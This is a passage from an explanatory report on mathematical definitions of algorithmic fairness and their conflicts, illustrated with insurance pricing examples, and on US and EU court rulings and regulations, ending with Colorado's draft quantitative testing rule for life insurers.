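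The conflict can disappear when losses vary in size, as they usually do. Elzayn and Goldin give a counterexample, adapted here to money. Losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1,000. The insurer can tell only whether a person's loss will be above 500, and charges 250 or 750 accordingly. Group A makes up 10 percent of the people with losses below 500 and 90 percent of those with losses above 500, and group B makes up the rest. Within each half, the size of the loss is unrelated to group. People who pay the same price then have the same average loss in both groups, and people with the same loss pay the same price. Both criteria hold, although the average loss is 700 in A and 300 in B and the prices are far from perfect predictions.

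The example relies on a sudden jump in price, from 250 for a person who loses 499 to 750 for a person who loses 501. Elzayn and Goldin prove that the conflict returns under two conditions. First, the share of people who belong to A must either never fall or never rise as losses increase. Second, the average prices that people pay at any two levels of loss must differ by no more than the losses do. Real premiums should usually meet the second condition, because a driver whose crash costs 1,000 more than another's will rarely have paid 1,000 more for cover. The conflict should therefore usually apply to real prices when one group becomes steadily more common as losses increase.

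*No-Free-Fairness* (Than 2026) proves a different kind of limit, which holds for any non-negative measure of error, including errors in predicted amounts. If a rule must be equally accurate for two groups, its overall error cannot be lower than the best rule's error on the group that is harder to predict. In the insurance example, the lowest possible mean squared error is 6.4 million for group A and 2.8 million for group B, because A's members claim more often and their losses vary more. To equalise these errors without making the predictions for A worse, the insurer could overcharge every member of B by about 1,900. That would not make the pricing fairer, so equal accuracy can be a bad requirement even though it is mathematically natural.

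### Conflicting goals in a tariff

*Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing* (Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich, October 2026) examines which combinations of goals insurers can achieve through the way they build a price list, or tariff. The insurer sorts customers into classes, sets a price for each class, and may then add surcharges to some classes and give rebates to others.

They assume that each customer has a known risk price, which corresponds to the best-estimate price in this report. One goal is to keep premiums close to risk prices, and L, the average squared difference between the two, measures how far premiums are from that goal. Another goal is to give the classes similar mixes of protected groups, so that a customer's class reveals little about their group. Γ measures how far the classes are from this second goal. It is the average squared distance between the group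 shares of two classes, weighted by class size, and is zero when every class has the same mix.

Charging everyone exactly their risk price requires at least one class for each risk price, and Γ then has a minimum value, Γ₀. Hansen and colleagues prove that Γ₀ is zero only if risk price and group are statistically independent. They also prove a lower bound on the error that any smaller value of Γ requires. If the regulator and the insurer consider the same population, and d is the smallest difference between two risk prices, then

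L ≥ (d² / 4) × (Γ₀ − Γ)

In the example with groups A and B, d is 200 and Γ₀ is 0.8. Sorting customers by place alone lowers Γ to 0.36, so the error L must be at least 4,400, and its actual value is 6,400. Putting all customers in a single class lowers Γ to zero, so L must be at least 8,000, but its actual value is 32,000.

A third goal is that no protected group pays more or less than its risk prices on average. Hansen and colleagues illustrate the conflict with an invented motor insurer that has eight risk prices between 88 and 116 and three protected groups of equal size. Group 1 tends to have low risk prices and group 3 high ones. The table shows the effect of merging neighbouring prices into fewer classes. Surcharges and rebates could bring every group's average overcharge or undercharge to zero, and the last column gives the smallest increase in L this would require.

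| Classes | L | Γ | Average overcharge, group 1 | Average overcharge, group 3 | Extra error to remove both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.116 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.97 | 0.107 | 0.20 | −0.23 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 8.43 | 0.094 | 0.47 | −0.49 | 1.47 |
| 2 | 19.05 | 0.067 | 1.07 | −1.12 | impossible |

The more similar the classes are in their mix of groups, the more the low-risk group subsidises the high-risk group. Whether that is good or bad depends on one's view of solidarity. With two classes, the insurer has too few adjustable prices to compensate three groups.

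A regulator cannot work out from Γ alone how much error compensation requires. Hansen and colleagues construct a family of tariffs in which Γ is always 1/24 and full compensation is always possible, but the error it requires has no upper limit. They allow any premiums, even negative ones, as long as surcharges and rebates cancel out. A rule against negative premiums could make some of these targets unreachable.

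### The Pokémon theorem

The results so far show that particular criteria cannot all be satisfied at once. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that no finite list of criteria, however long, is enough for an auditor to certify a model as fair. They named the theorem after Pokémon, a game in which players try to catch every creature.

If an insurer charges 4 cents a mile, customers who drive 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 miles a year pay premiums of $200, $400 or $600.

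| | Pays 200 | Pays 400 | Pays 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Group B | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Difference, δ | −25 | +50 | −25 |

Each group is a distribution, which here is a list of three shares. The difference between the groups is the list δ, which can be drawn as an arrow in three-dimensional space. A criterion that compares the averages of some quantity in the two groups is also a list of three numbers. For the average premium, it is (200, 400, 600). To apply the criterion, multiply each number by the matching entry in δ and add up the results:

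200 × (−0.25) + 400 × 0.50 + 600 × (−0.25) = 0

The average premium is 400 in both groups, so the criterion holds. Geometrically, its direction is at right angles to δ. But the criterion "equal shares pay the top price" fails, because the dot product of its list, (0, 0, 1), with δ is −0.25 rather than zero.

The proof works the same way for any number of criteria:

1. Suppose the groups differ, so δ is not zero.
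2. Suppose every criterion on the checklist holds, so all of them are at right angles to δ.
3. Take δ itself as a new criterion. Multiplying δ by itself gives its squared length, which is greater than zero.
4. The new criterion therefore fails, and it was not on the checklist.

When facts about people, such as exact mileage, can take infinitely many values, Matsui Smola and Smola use a kernel, a mathematical tool that represents each distribution as a point in a space with infinitely many dimensions. The argument is otherwise unchanged.

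The proof assumes that the groups differ, so it doesn't rule out a checklist that only identical groups can pass. The mileage example has such a checklist, because groups with the same average premium and the same share paying the top price must have the same distribution. With infinitely many possible values, no finite checklist can do this. Given m criteria, we can divide the possible values into m + 2 regions and look for a way to shift people between them that leaves every criterion unchanged. This gives m + 1 equations, one for each criterion and one to keep the total at 100 percent. Since there are m + 2 unknowns, some nonzero shift always satisfies the equations, so two different groups can pass.

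### Whether every difference is unfair

The theorem shows that a finite checklist can miss a difference between groups. To conclude that the checklist can miss unfairness, one must also assume that a fair model leaves no detectable difference between groups, and few people would accept that assumption once they saw what it implies.

Under the flat price of 400 in the example with groups A and B, everyone pays the same. But 80 percent of A and only 20 percent of B live in the city, so the criterion that equal shares of each group live in the city fails. Under the theorem's definition, the flat price is therefore unfair because of where people live, which the insurer neither chose nor used. Matsui Smola and Smola write that unfairness originates in the data, not in the algorithm. They acknowledge that the failed criterion shows only that the groups differ, and that whether the difference matters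 depends on the application.

The assumption is more plausible if the criteria are limited to the prices people pay, and the flat price then satisfies all of them. But requiring both groups to have the same distribution of prices is the independence criterion, which supporters of actuarial fairness reject. Other conceptions of fairness do not compare distributions. For example, the weighted-average test for proxy discrimination compares an insurer's prices with best-estimate prices, so the theorem does not apply to it. Matsui Smola and Smola say that individual and causal notions of fairness fall outside their framework.

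The theorem gives auditors a reason to be careful with averages. In the mileage example, A and B had equal average premiums, even though half of B paid 600 and only a quarter of A did. An insurer whose software searches for profitable prices that pass a known list of tests could end up with such differences without anyone intending them. How large they can be has to be determined from data. When Matsui Smola and Smola used the best possible criteria for each dataset, two criteria were enough to make the remaining difference in the COMPAS data too small to measure.

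### Approximate fairness

The impossibility theorems concern exact equality, which no real dataset shows. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, in which the data must approach perfect prediction or equal base rates as the permitted violations of their three conditions shrink towards zero. That leaves open how far the data can be from either case when a regulator allows violations of a few percentage points.

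There is often a good deal. Elzayn and Goldin report that Bell and colleagues, in *The possibility of fairness* (2023), found that small violations can make several criteria approximately achievable in practice, and that better models make this easier. Arithmetic with the COMPAS base rates of 51 and 39 percent shows why. A tool with an FNR of 0.40 and a PPV of 0.62 in both groups would have FPRs of 0.38 and 0.24, a gap of about 15 points. A different tool could spread the difference across all three rates:

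| | Black defendants | White defendants | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR | 0.33 | 0.27 | 6 |
| FNR | 0.43 | 0.37 | 6 |
| PPV | 0.64 | 0.60 | 4 |

Independence and separation can also come close to holding together. For a yes-or-no decision, let ε be the gap in selection rates and ρ the larger of the gaps in TPR and FPR. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that in each group

|TPR − FPR| ≤ (ε + ρ) / |p_A − p_B|

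A tool that flags 65 percent of reoffenders and 30 percent of other defendants in both groups has a TPR − FPR of 0.35. If the groups' base rates are 12 points apart, ε + ρ must be at least 0.042. The tool has equal error rates, and its selection rates differ by only about 4 points. That difference would be smaller if the base rates were closer.

Approximate fairness can still require sacrificing other goals. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) examined pretrial release decisions, also using Broward County data, and found that the trade-off between public safety and satisfying fairness criteria can be large in practice. A regulator must also decide how large a gap between groups is acceptable, which can't be derived from a theorem. A gap of 6 points in the false positive rate means 60 more people wrongly flagged for every 1,000 who would not have reoffended.

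### Hedden's coin flips

A more radical reply is that most of the conflicting criteria were never requirements of fairness, so an algorithm can violate them without being unfair. The philosopher Brian Hedden argued for this in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), using an imaginary case in which each person holds a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads. The chances vary from coin to coin, and the people are divided between two rooms. A predictor uses the number on each person's coin as their score and predicts heads if it is above one half, ignoring which room the person is in.

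This predictor seems fair to everyone, because it uses the only relevant fact about each person, has that fact right, and applies the same rule to everybody. Suppose, for illustration, that the first room has ten coins with a 90 percent chance of heads and ten with a 10 percent chance, while the second has ten with a 60 percent chance and ten with a 40 percent chance. The table shows the expected results.

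| | Room 1 | Room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| FPR | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| FNR | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| PPV | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Average score when the coin lands heads | 0.82 | 0.52 |

The predictor fails separation badly, even though the base rates are equal. It also fails independence, because the scores are distributed differently in the two rooms, but it remains calibrated within each room. Hedden concludes that a perfectly fair predictor can violate every standard criterion he considers except calibration within groups, so none of the others is necessary for fairness. If that is right, the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues presents no dilemma, because fairness requires at most one of its three conditions.

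One objection is that rooms are not like races. Nobody has suffered because of their room, and earlier mistreatment of the people in a room did not bias their coins. A high FPR among Black defendants may matter because it adds to a history of wrongful suspicion, which the coin example deliberately leaves out. Hedden's defenders can reply that the unfairness then lies in that history, or in how courts use the scores, and not in the predictions. This distinction is reasonable, but it limits the conclusion to the predictions, and a court deciding whether to detain people based on a score needs to know whether the whole practice is fair.

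Each coin is also labeled with its true chance, whereas no insurer knows its customers' true chances. A predictor given only each room's average would assign everyone a score of 0.5 and still be calibrated.

Hedden's argument is limited when applied to insurance, mainly because it concerns predictions, and a premium is a decision about who pays. The best-estimate list resembles the labels on the coins, so the argument suggests that the estimates behind it are unfair to no one, however large the gap between A and B. A supporter of solidarity can accept this and still want everyone to pay 400, since that price is not meant to estimate anyone's risk and so does not misstate it.

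### What the theorems imply for specifying a value

If two criteria cannot both be met, then either at least one of them is not necessary for fairness or fairness is sometimes unattainable. Some people may accept the second possibility and conclude that courts should not use imperfect risk scores at all, but the same theorem applies to a judge's own estimates of risk. In insurance, anyone who treats both criteria as necessary has to call every available price list unfair, and would still need another standard for choosing one, because an insurer has to charge some price.

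The theorems do not show that fairness cannot be fully reduced to formal criteria. Each criterion can be met on its own, so a specification could consistently adopt just one or assign different criteria to different settings. Matsui Smola and Smola suggest, for example, that courts might prioritize equal error rates, while employers might prioritize selecting both groups at the same rate. An auditor could check compliance with such a rule, but whether it captured what people mean by fairness would remain a moral question. Examples such as Hedden's are better evidence on that question than the proofs are.

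The proofs are most useful before anyone builds a system, because they can show that a draft specification is impossible to meet. A regulator who planned to require both equal distributions of premiums and equal average losses at every price would only need to know that A costs 560 on average and B costs 240 to see that no insurer could comply.

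## Court rulings and regulations that chose between definitions

A judge who hears a complaint about a price has to decide whether the price is lawful, even when definitions of fairness conflict. Often the statute forbids people to "discriminate" without defining the word. Other courts, employers and insurers later treat the decision as a definition. Courts and regulators have made such choices about pensions, insurance, housing and credit, and some have later reversed them.

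### Pensions priced by sex

In the 1970s the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power paid its retired employees monthly pensions for life, financed partly by deductions from their wages. Women live longer than men on average, so their pensions cost more. The department therefore deducted 14.84 percent more from a woman's wages than from the wages of a man with the same salary. Women who worked there sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate against "any individual" because of sex. The Supreme Court decided the case in *Los Angeles Dept. of Water & Power v. Manhart* (1978).

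Both sides said they wanted equal treatment, but the department compared men and women as classes, and women would draw out more than men. The women compared individuals, and a man and a woman with the same job and salary took home different pay even though nobody knew which would live longer.

The Court accepted the department's mortality figures but ruled for the women. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that Title VII protects individuals, and that "even a true generalization about the class is an insufficient reason" for disadvantaging someone it does not fit. Many women die younger than the average man, but they had also paid the higher contribution. The department argued that it was charging for longevity rather than sex, but sex was the only fact it had used to predict how long its employees would live.

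The majority's rule stops employers from using averages based on the traits listed in Title VII, such as race and sex, but lets them use averages based on other facts. Its point about generalisations is broader and, taken literally, would forbid most insurance pricing, because every risk class contains people who are unlike its average. Chief Justice Warren Burger argued in dissent that nobody can know how long a particular employee will live, so using the average for the employee's sex was the most individual treatment possible.

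The remedy was equal contributions. If all employees earned the same, and the department's 10,000 men each paid 100 while its 2,000 women each paid 114.84, an equal contribution of 102.47 would raise the same total. Men would pay about 2.5 percent more and women nearly 11 percent less. The department complained that men would subsidise women. Stevens answered that good risks always subsidise bad ones in a pool. Unmarried workers, for example, help to pay for the pensions of married ones. In his view, "nothing more than habit makes one 'subsidy' seem less fair than the other."

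Equal contributions are a worse bargain for men, who can expect to draw their pensions for fewer years. The Court held in a footnote that men would have no claim, because even a completely neutral practice will affect some groups more than others. It had chosen equal treatment of individuals over both actuarial fairness and equal value for groups.

Stevens still allowed employers to give retired men and women equal sums and let them buy annuities (incomes for life) on the open market, where insurers charged by sex. Under a similar plan in Arizona, state employees could save part of their pay and buy an annuity from one of several companies the state had selected, all of which paid women less per month than men who had saved the same amount. In *Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris* (1983), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that this was also discrimination, because the state had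 chosen the companies and made their terms part of the job. The rule applied only to contributions made from August 1983, because refunds and back payments could have endangered pension funds.

Both rulings bind employers, not insurers. A woman who bought an annuity on her own could still receive less per month than a man who bought from the same company under the same mortality table, and she had no claim under Title VII.

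### The European ban on sex-based premiums

In 2004 the European Union adopted a directive on equal treatment of men and women in the supply of goods and services. Its general rule barred insurers from using sex to set different premiums in contracts made after 21 December 2007. But member states could keep proportionate differences where accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. This exemption for actuarial fairness had no end date.

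Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer association, challenged Belgium's use of the exemption, and the country's Constitutional Court asked the European Court of Justice whether the exemption was valid. On 1 March 2011 the European court struck it down, giving insurers until 21 December 2012 to adapt.

The court decided the case without weighing actuarial evidence. The EU's Council of ministers had questioned whether men and women were in comparable situations when their risks differed. The court replied that the directive was based on the assumption that they were, so an exemption of unlimited length worked against the directive's purpose and conflicted with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Legislators could choose when to act on equality in insurance, but once they had acted they had to be consistent. Juliane Kokott, the court's advocate general, had offered a broader reason in an advisory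 opinion. She argued that insurers used sex as a substitute for differences in habits and working lives because it was easier to record.

The ruling left open how insurers could use facts correlated with sex. The European Commission's guidance of December 2011 allowed such facts if they were risk factors in their own right. A motor insurer could charge more for a powerful engine, for instance, even though men drive more powerful cars on average. The guidance includes no test of how much of a genuine risk factor's weight comes from its correlation with sex.

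Suppose group A in the example were men and group B were women. After the ban, an insurer could replace the best-estimate prices with the unaware ones, 560 in the city and 240 in the country. A rural man would pay 160 less than before, and an urban woman 160 more. Address would still act partly as a proxy for sex, but the insurer would comply with the guidance because living in a city is itself a risk factor in this market.

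### Why sex-based pricing survived in the United States

Federal laws have restricted sex discrimination in American employment, housing and credit since the 1960s and 1970s, but Krippner's *Gendered Market Devices* describes insurance as one of the last markets where sellers may openly and legally discriminate by sex. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 ended the practice in health insurance. Before then, no federal statute had regulated how insurers set their rates. Krippner lists only six states besides California that forbid motor insurers to set rates by sex, and such bans are even rarer for other kinds of insurance.

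Insurers usually defend using sex in pricing by saying that it is convenient, cheap to record and easy to verify. Krippner argues that it is convenient because insurers built it into the tools they use to price risk. She compares these tools with the job evaluation systems that companies introduced in the 1940s and 1950s. Those systems rated jobs done mainly by men and those done mainly by women on separate scales, so nobody compared them directly and unequal pay looked like the result of measurement. Krippner also links the persistence of sex in pricing to mutualism, the old practice of sharing risks within a close group, which shaped how insurers thought about their customers.

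This account explains why charging by sex seemed natural to insurers better than it explains why they could continue. European insurers also priced by sex, but they had to stop less than two years after the Court of Justice ruled against them. American campaigners had no comparable ruling. Congress had left insurance regulation mostly to the states in 1945, so campaigners had to win state by state. Most of the legal challenges that feminist activists brought in the 1980s and 1990s failed, though Krippner does not set out to explain why.

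### Banning a variable by name

California banned the use of gender in motor insurance prices in January 2019. Krippner reports that regulators wanted insurance to be consistent with a new state law that let residents identify as non-binary on official documents. The decision did not depend on whether men and women still had different accident costs. In September 2026 California proposed to ban the use of marital status too.

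A ban on a named variable is about as close as insurance law comes to a checkable constraint. An official can read an insurer's pricing formula to see whether it includes marital status, without having to measure outcomes, judge whether a business reason is good enough or determine what anyone intended. The ban also applies no matter how well the variable predicts claims, as in *Manhart*.

Deciding whether insurers may use a variable still requires a value judgement. Where single drivers pay more, a woman's premium can rise when her husband dies, although her driving has not changed. Many people would find that unfair. But if married drivers do cost insurers less on average, banning the use of marital status raises their premiums to lower those of single drivers, and some married drivers will be poorer than the single drivers they subsidise.

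Insurers can also keep using facts correlated with the banned one. A discount for insuring two cars would go more often to couples, and it could be justified if each car in a two-car household covers fewer miles. An official who only checks the list of variables cannot tell how much of the discount reflects lower mileage and how much reflects marriage. To separate the two, the insurer would need to know who is married, but it may stop asking once it can no longer use the answer to set prices.

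### The disparate impact test

Disparate impact deals with practices that mention no protected attribute. The Supreme Court introduced the theory in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power required a high school diploma and passing scores on two general tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded Black workers far more often than white workers, and the company could not show that they were related to job performance. The Court held that the requirements violated Title VII even if the company had not meant to discriminate.

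Courts usually apply the theory in three steps, with each side having to prove something in turn:

1. The plaintiff shows that a practice harms a protected group disproportionately.
2. The defendant shows that the practice serves a legitimate interest.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would serve that interest.

Nixon Peabody's *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026) notes that courts differ on whether the burden returns to the plaintiff at the third step.

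Suppose the insurer in the example sells home insurance at the unaware prices of 560 and 240. A plaintiff can pass the first step by showing that members of A pay 496 on average and members of B pay 304. The insurer replies that place predicts claims. The plaintiff then proposes the discrimination-free prices of 500 and 300, which bring in the same total and reduce the gap between the groups' average prices from 192 to 120.

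The result depends on whether a court takes the insurer's interest to be covering its claims or matching premiums to risk. The plaintiff's prices cover claims equally well but match risk less closely, raising the average squared difference between premiums and expected losses from 6,400 to 10,000. The plaintiff could also propose the flat price of 400, which removes the gap completely, though it matches risk least closely of all. The first step is mostly arithmetic, but the second and third require judgements about which interests count and how much accuracy an insurer must give up.

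In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court considered whether the Fair Housing Act of 1968 allows disparate-impact claims. Texas awarded federal tax credits to developers of low-income housing, and a nonprofit complained that the state had approved too many projects in Black inner-city areas and too few in white suburbs. Texas had approved credits for 49.7 percent of the units proposed in areas where fewer than a tenth of residents were white, compared with 37.4 percent where at least nine tenths were.

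The Court ruled five to four that the Act covers disparate impact. Justice Anthony Kennedy relied partly on a phrase that forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, which refers to a result, not a motive. Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that a person acts "because of" race only if race is a reason for the action.

Kennedy also set limits on such claims. A plaintiff cannot rely on a statistical disparity alone and must identify a policy that caused it. Defendants must be allowed to explain their policies, and courts should avoid remedies that amount to racial quotas. When the case returned to the trial court, the nonprofit lost in 2016 because it had not shown that a specific policy caused the disparity.

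### The housing department's changing rule

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) enforces the Fair Housing Act and has applied it to home insurance. HUD has repeatedly changed its written test for disparate impact, although the Act has stayed the same.

| HUD rule | Test | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | The three steps, with the plaintiff proving that a less discriminatory alternative exists | Took effect |
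| 2020 | The plaintiff must allege more at the start, and the alternative must be equally effective without materially higher costs | A federal court blocked it before it took effect |
| 2023 | The 2013 test again | Took effect |
| January 2026 proposal | No HUD test; courts decide | Not final when HUD reopened comments in August 2026 |

The change at the third step could decide the home insurance case. The plaintiff's prices of 500 and 300 predict losses less accurately than the insurer's own, so they would probably fail a requirement of equal effectiveness. The 2013 wording lacks that requirement, so the plaintiff could win under it.

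When HUD restored the 2013 test, it said the test was "more consistent" with more than 50 years of practice in courts and the department, according to ABA Banking Journal. Insurers had long objected that the test threatened risk-based pricing, and one of their trade associations had challenged it in court. Consumer Finance Monitor's *HUD proposes to remove its Fair Housing Act disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that a judge ruled for HUD in September 2023 and that the case then went to appeal. By December 2025, HUD had told the appeals court that it intended to reconsider the rule.

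HUD's January 2026 proposal (HUD, 2026) followed an April 2025 executive order in which President Trump told agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible. The order states that the law guarantees equal opportunity, not equal outcomes. HUD adds that its rules created "a presumption of unlawful discrimination when any variance in outcomes exists". That is an exaggeration, since HUD acknowledges in the same document that a practice with a discriminatory effect may be lawful if the defendant can justify it.

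HUD has a better argument about its own authority. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges must interpret statutes for themselves and need not defer to an agency's reading. HUD concludes that courts should define disparate impact under the Act, and that a fixed rule cannot keep up with their decisions. It also says that removing the rule would change nobody's rights. Plaintiffs could still bring claims, because the decision in *Inclusive Communities* still stands. But Georgetown Law's *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* argues that claims could become harder to bring, because plaintiffs would have to rely on more complex case law. Landlords and insurers would also no longer have a single written test to follow.

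In August, HUD (2026) proposed in a supplementary notice to remove disparate impact from a separate set of rules, issued under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which apply to organisations that receive federal money. HUD argues that to avoid liability, an organisation has to check its outcomes by race and may then treat people differently by race to even them out, which the Constitution almost always forbids. HUD also objects that the racial categories used to measure disparities are arbitrary.

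The worry about racial balancing is serious. Kennedy shared it in 2015, and he responded by limiting the theory but keeping it. Checking outcomes by race does not require treating individuals differently by race, as the discrimination-free prices show, though the pressure to balance outcomes is greater where only treating the two groups differently can close a gap. HUD's Title VI argument also rests on an earlier Supreme Court ruling that Title VI forbids only intentional discrimination, whereas the Court has read the Fair Housing Act more broadly.

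HUD had not finalised its January proposal by August 2026. It accepted comments on the additional changes until 9 October and appears not to have issued a final rule by early December.

### The end of the effects test in credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate against applicants because of race, sex and several other traits. According to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, Regulation B, which implements the Act, stated from 1977 that Congress had intended an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which now issues the regulation, removed the test and added a statement that the Act does not permit it. The change took effect on 21 July. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the bureau received about 64,500 comments,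 most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed.

The bureau's main reason comes from the text of the Act. WBK's *CFPB Adopts Final Amendments to ECOA Regulations* summarises the bureau's view that the Act lacks the language that supports disparate impact in some other discrimination laws. The Fair Housing Act, for example, includes the phrase "otherwise make unavailable", while the credit law only forbids lenders to "discriminate". Opponents reply that Congress, courts and regulators had accepted the effects test for 50 years. Both arguments have some force, because the wording does differ and the Congress of the 1970s discussed the effects test when it was working on the law.

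*Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) quotes Odette Williamson of the National Consumer Law Center as saying that credit discrimination persists, sometimes "in new and disguised ways", in financial products that use AI. A test based on intent is poorly suited to a model that finds a proxy for a protected trait without anyone at the bank noticing. Rouzer also cites evidence that lenders deny mortgages to applicants of colour more often than to white applicants with similar credit scores and incomes. This disparity is a reason to investigate, but it would not prove a disparate impact claim under the Supreme Court's 2015 approach, because it does not identify the policy responsible.

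A rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 changed how Regulation B defines discrimination. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau replaced a test of effects and justifications with a test of intent, although Congress had not changed the word "discriminate" in the statute. Suppose a bank offers overdrafts only to customers above a certain income, and the limit excludes more women than men. Under the old test, the limit could violate the regulation unless the bank could justify it as a way of judging who would repay. Under the new test, which resembles the narrowest definition of proxy discrimination, the limit violates the regulation only if the bank intended to disadvantage women.

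Courts may change the test again. Fair housing groups and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, sued the bureau in Washington in May. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) finds it notable that they did not ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case continues. The parties have until 12 January 2027 to file their written arguments. The same article expects the dispute to reach the Supreme Court and thinks the bureau may well win there. Two other organisations filed a separate suit in Massachusetts in October.

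The Department of Justice also removed disparate impact from its Title VI rules in December 2025. Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission has stopped enforcing disparate impact claims.

Many states have not followed. In September, 14 state attorneys general issued guidance saying they would continue to enforce federal and state civil rights protections, including in housing and lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). Some state laws expressly recognise disparate impact. According to National Law Review, plaintiffs in a lawsuit accuse HUD of using its funding conditions to stop state and local agencies from pursuing such claims even in those states. In a state whose law applies the effects test to credit, the bank's income limit could comply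 with Regulation B and still be illegal discrimination.

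## Colorado's attempt to write a numerical test for unfair discrimination

Colorado officials tried to write a numerical test for part of the state's law against unfair discrimination in insurance. The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Protecting Consumers from Unfair Discrimination in Insurance Practices* (2021), usually called SB21-169, forbids insurers to discriminate unfairly by race, sex, religion, disability and several other traits. It deals mainly with external consumer data, such as credit scores, locations, purchasing habits and social media habits, which insurers use to supplement their traditional questions. In *Support for SB21-169* (2021), a letter urging the governor to sign the bill, consumer groups wrote that such data and the algorithms built on it could, "perhaps inadvertently", perpetuate systemic racism.

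### The definition in the 2021 statute

Under the statute, unfair discrimination includes any use of external data, or of a model built on it, that meets three conditions:

1. The data or model is correlated with a protected attribute.
2. Using it results in a disproportionately negative outcome for people with that attribute.
3. The negative outcome "exceeds the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", including losses and underwriting costs.

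Almost any useful rating factor meets the first condition. The second resembles the opening step of a disparate impact claim. The third incorporates actuarial fairness, because an insurer can defend an unequal outcome by pointing to unequal losses. But the legislature didn't say how much inequality a given difference in losses justifies. The wording is also hard to apply literally, since it compares a negative outcome, which is a sum of money or a refusal, with a correlation, which is a number between −1 and 1.

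Suppose the insurer in the example with groups A and B charges the unaware prices, 560 in the city and 240 in the country. One reading of the third condition compares the groups. Members of A pay 192 more than members of B on average and cost 320 more, so the price difference does not exceed the difference in losses, and the prices are lawful under this reading. Another reading compares the surcharge for living in the city, 320, with the losses that city living adds within each group, 200. Under this reading, the surcharge is 120 too high. Both comparisons use the same correct figures, and the statute supports either.

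The legislature left the choice to the state's insurance commissioner. The commissioner had to write rules giving insurers a way to show, "to the extent practicable", that they had tested for unfair discrimination. The commissioner also had to consider whether the rules would endanger insurers' solvency. The statute does not require insurers to ask customers for their race, so any test would have to work without that information or estimate it.

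### The steps of the 2023 draft

According to Mayer Brown's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulation On AI Testing For Life Insurers* (2023), the state's insurance regulator released a draft test on 27 September 2023. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources* applied only to life insurers that used external data in underwriting, which means deciding whom to insure and at what premium. These insurers would have run the test every year, in four steps:

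1. Estimate whether each applicant is Hispanic, Black, Asian Pacific Islander or white.
2. Compare each group's approval rate with that of white applicants. If the difference is statistically significant and is at least five percentage points, go to step 4.
3. Compare premiums per $1,000 of cover in the same way. If the difference is statistically significant and is at least 5 percent, go to step 4.
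4. Find out which external variables contribute to the difference, and correct it.

The comparisons in steps 2 and 3 used regression, which fits a formula to past data to estimate how an outcome varies with one factor while others stay the same. Insurers could control for policy type, amount of cover, age, gender and tobacco use. A difference counted as statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5 percent of the time (a p-value below 0.05).

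Because of the significance test, the result depends on the company's size. If an insurer approves 450 of 500 white applicants and 42 of 50 Black applicants, the gap is six points but the p-value is about 0.2, so the insurer has nothing more to do. An insurer with the same approval rates and 20 times as many applicants would have to go on to step 4. A gap of four points would never lead to step 4, although it means 40 more refusals for every 1,000 applicants.

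The threshold for premiums is ambiguous as well. One sentence of the draft compares a group's premium with the average for all policies, and the next refers only to "the difference in premium rate". Suppose Black customers hold 30 percent of an insurer's policies and pay 106, while white customers hold the rest and pay 100. Black customers then pay 6 percent more than white customers but only about 4 percent more than the overall average of 101.8. The insurer has to continue testing if the draft means the first comparison, but can stop if it means the second.

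No step of the test uses data on claims or deaths, so an insurer could complete it without knowing whether the customers it charged more were more likely to die. Yet the statute made losses part of the definition of unfair discrimination. The Division had in effect replaced "reasonable correlation" with two fixed thresholds.

### Estimating race from names and addresses

For the first step, the draft prescribed Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG), which estimates race from a person's names and address. It starts with the racial mix of people who share a surname, then adjusts for how common the first name and the neighbourhood are within each racial group. For each race r,

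P(r | surname, first name, place) ∝ P(r | surname) × P(first name | r) × P(place | r)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the last step is to scale the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose that half the people with an applicant's surname are Black and half are white, that the applicant's first name is twice as common among Black people as among white people, and that the applicant's neighbourhood contains three times as large a share of the Black population as of the white population. The odds that the applicant is Black are then 1 × 2 × 3, or 6 to 1, a probability of 86 percent. The formula assumes that names and addresses are unrelated among people of the same race.

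The American Academy of Actuaries (2023) warned the Division that insurers could get different test results depending on which census they used, and on whether they assigned each person to a single race or used probabilities for each race. The example with groups A and B shows how much the second choice can matter. Suppose the insurer charges the unaware prices and can infer group only from address. Each city resident then has an 80 percent chance of belonging to A, and each rural resident has a 20 percent chance.

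| How the auditor assigns group | Average paid by A | Average paid by B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True membership | 496 | 304 | 192 |
| Probabilities of 80 and 20 percent | 496 | 304 | 192 |
| Single most likely group | 560 | 240 | 320 |
| Single group, wrong at random for 20 percent | 458 | 342 | 115 |

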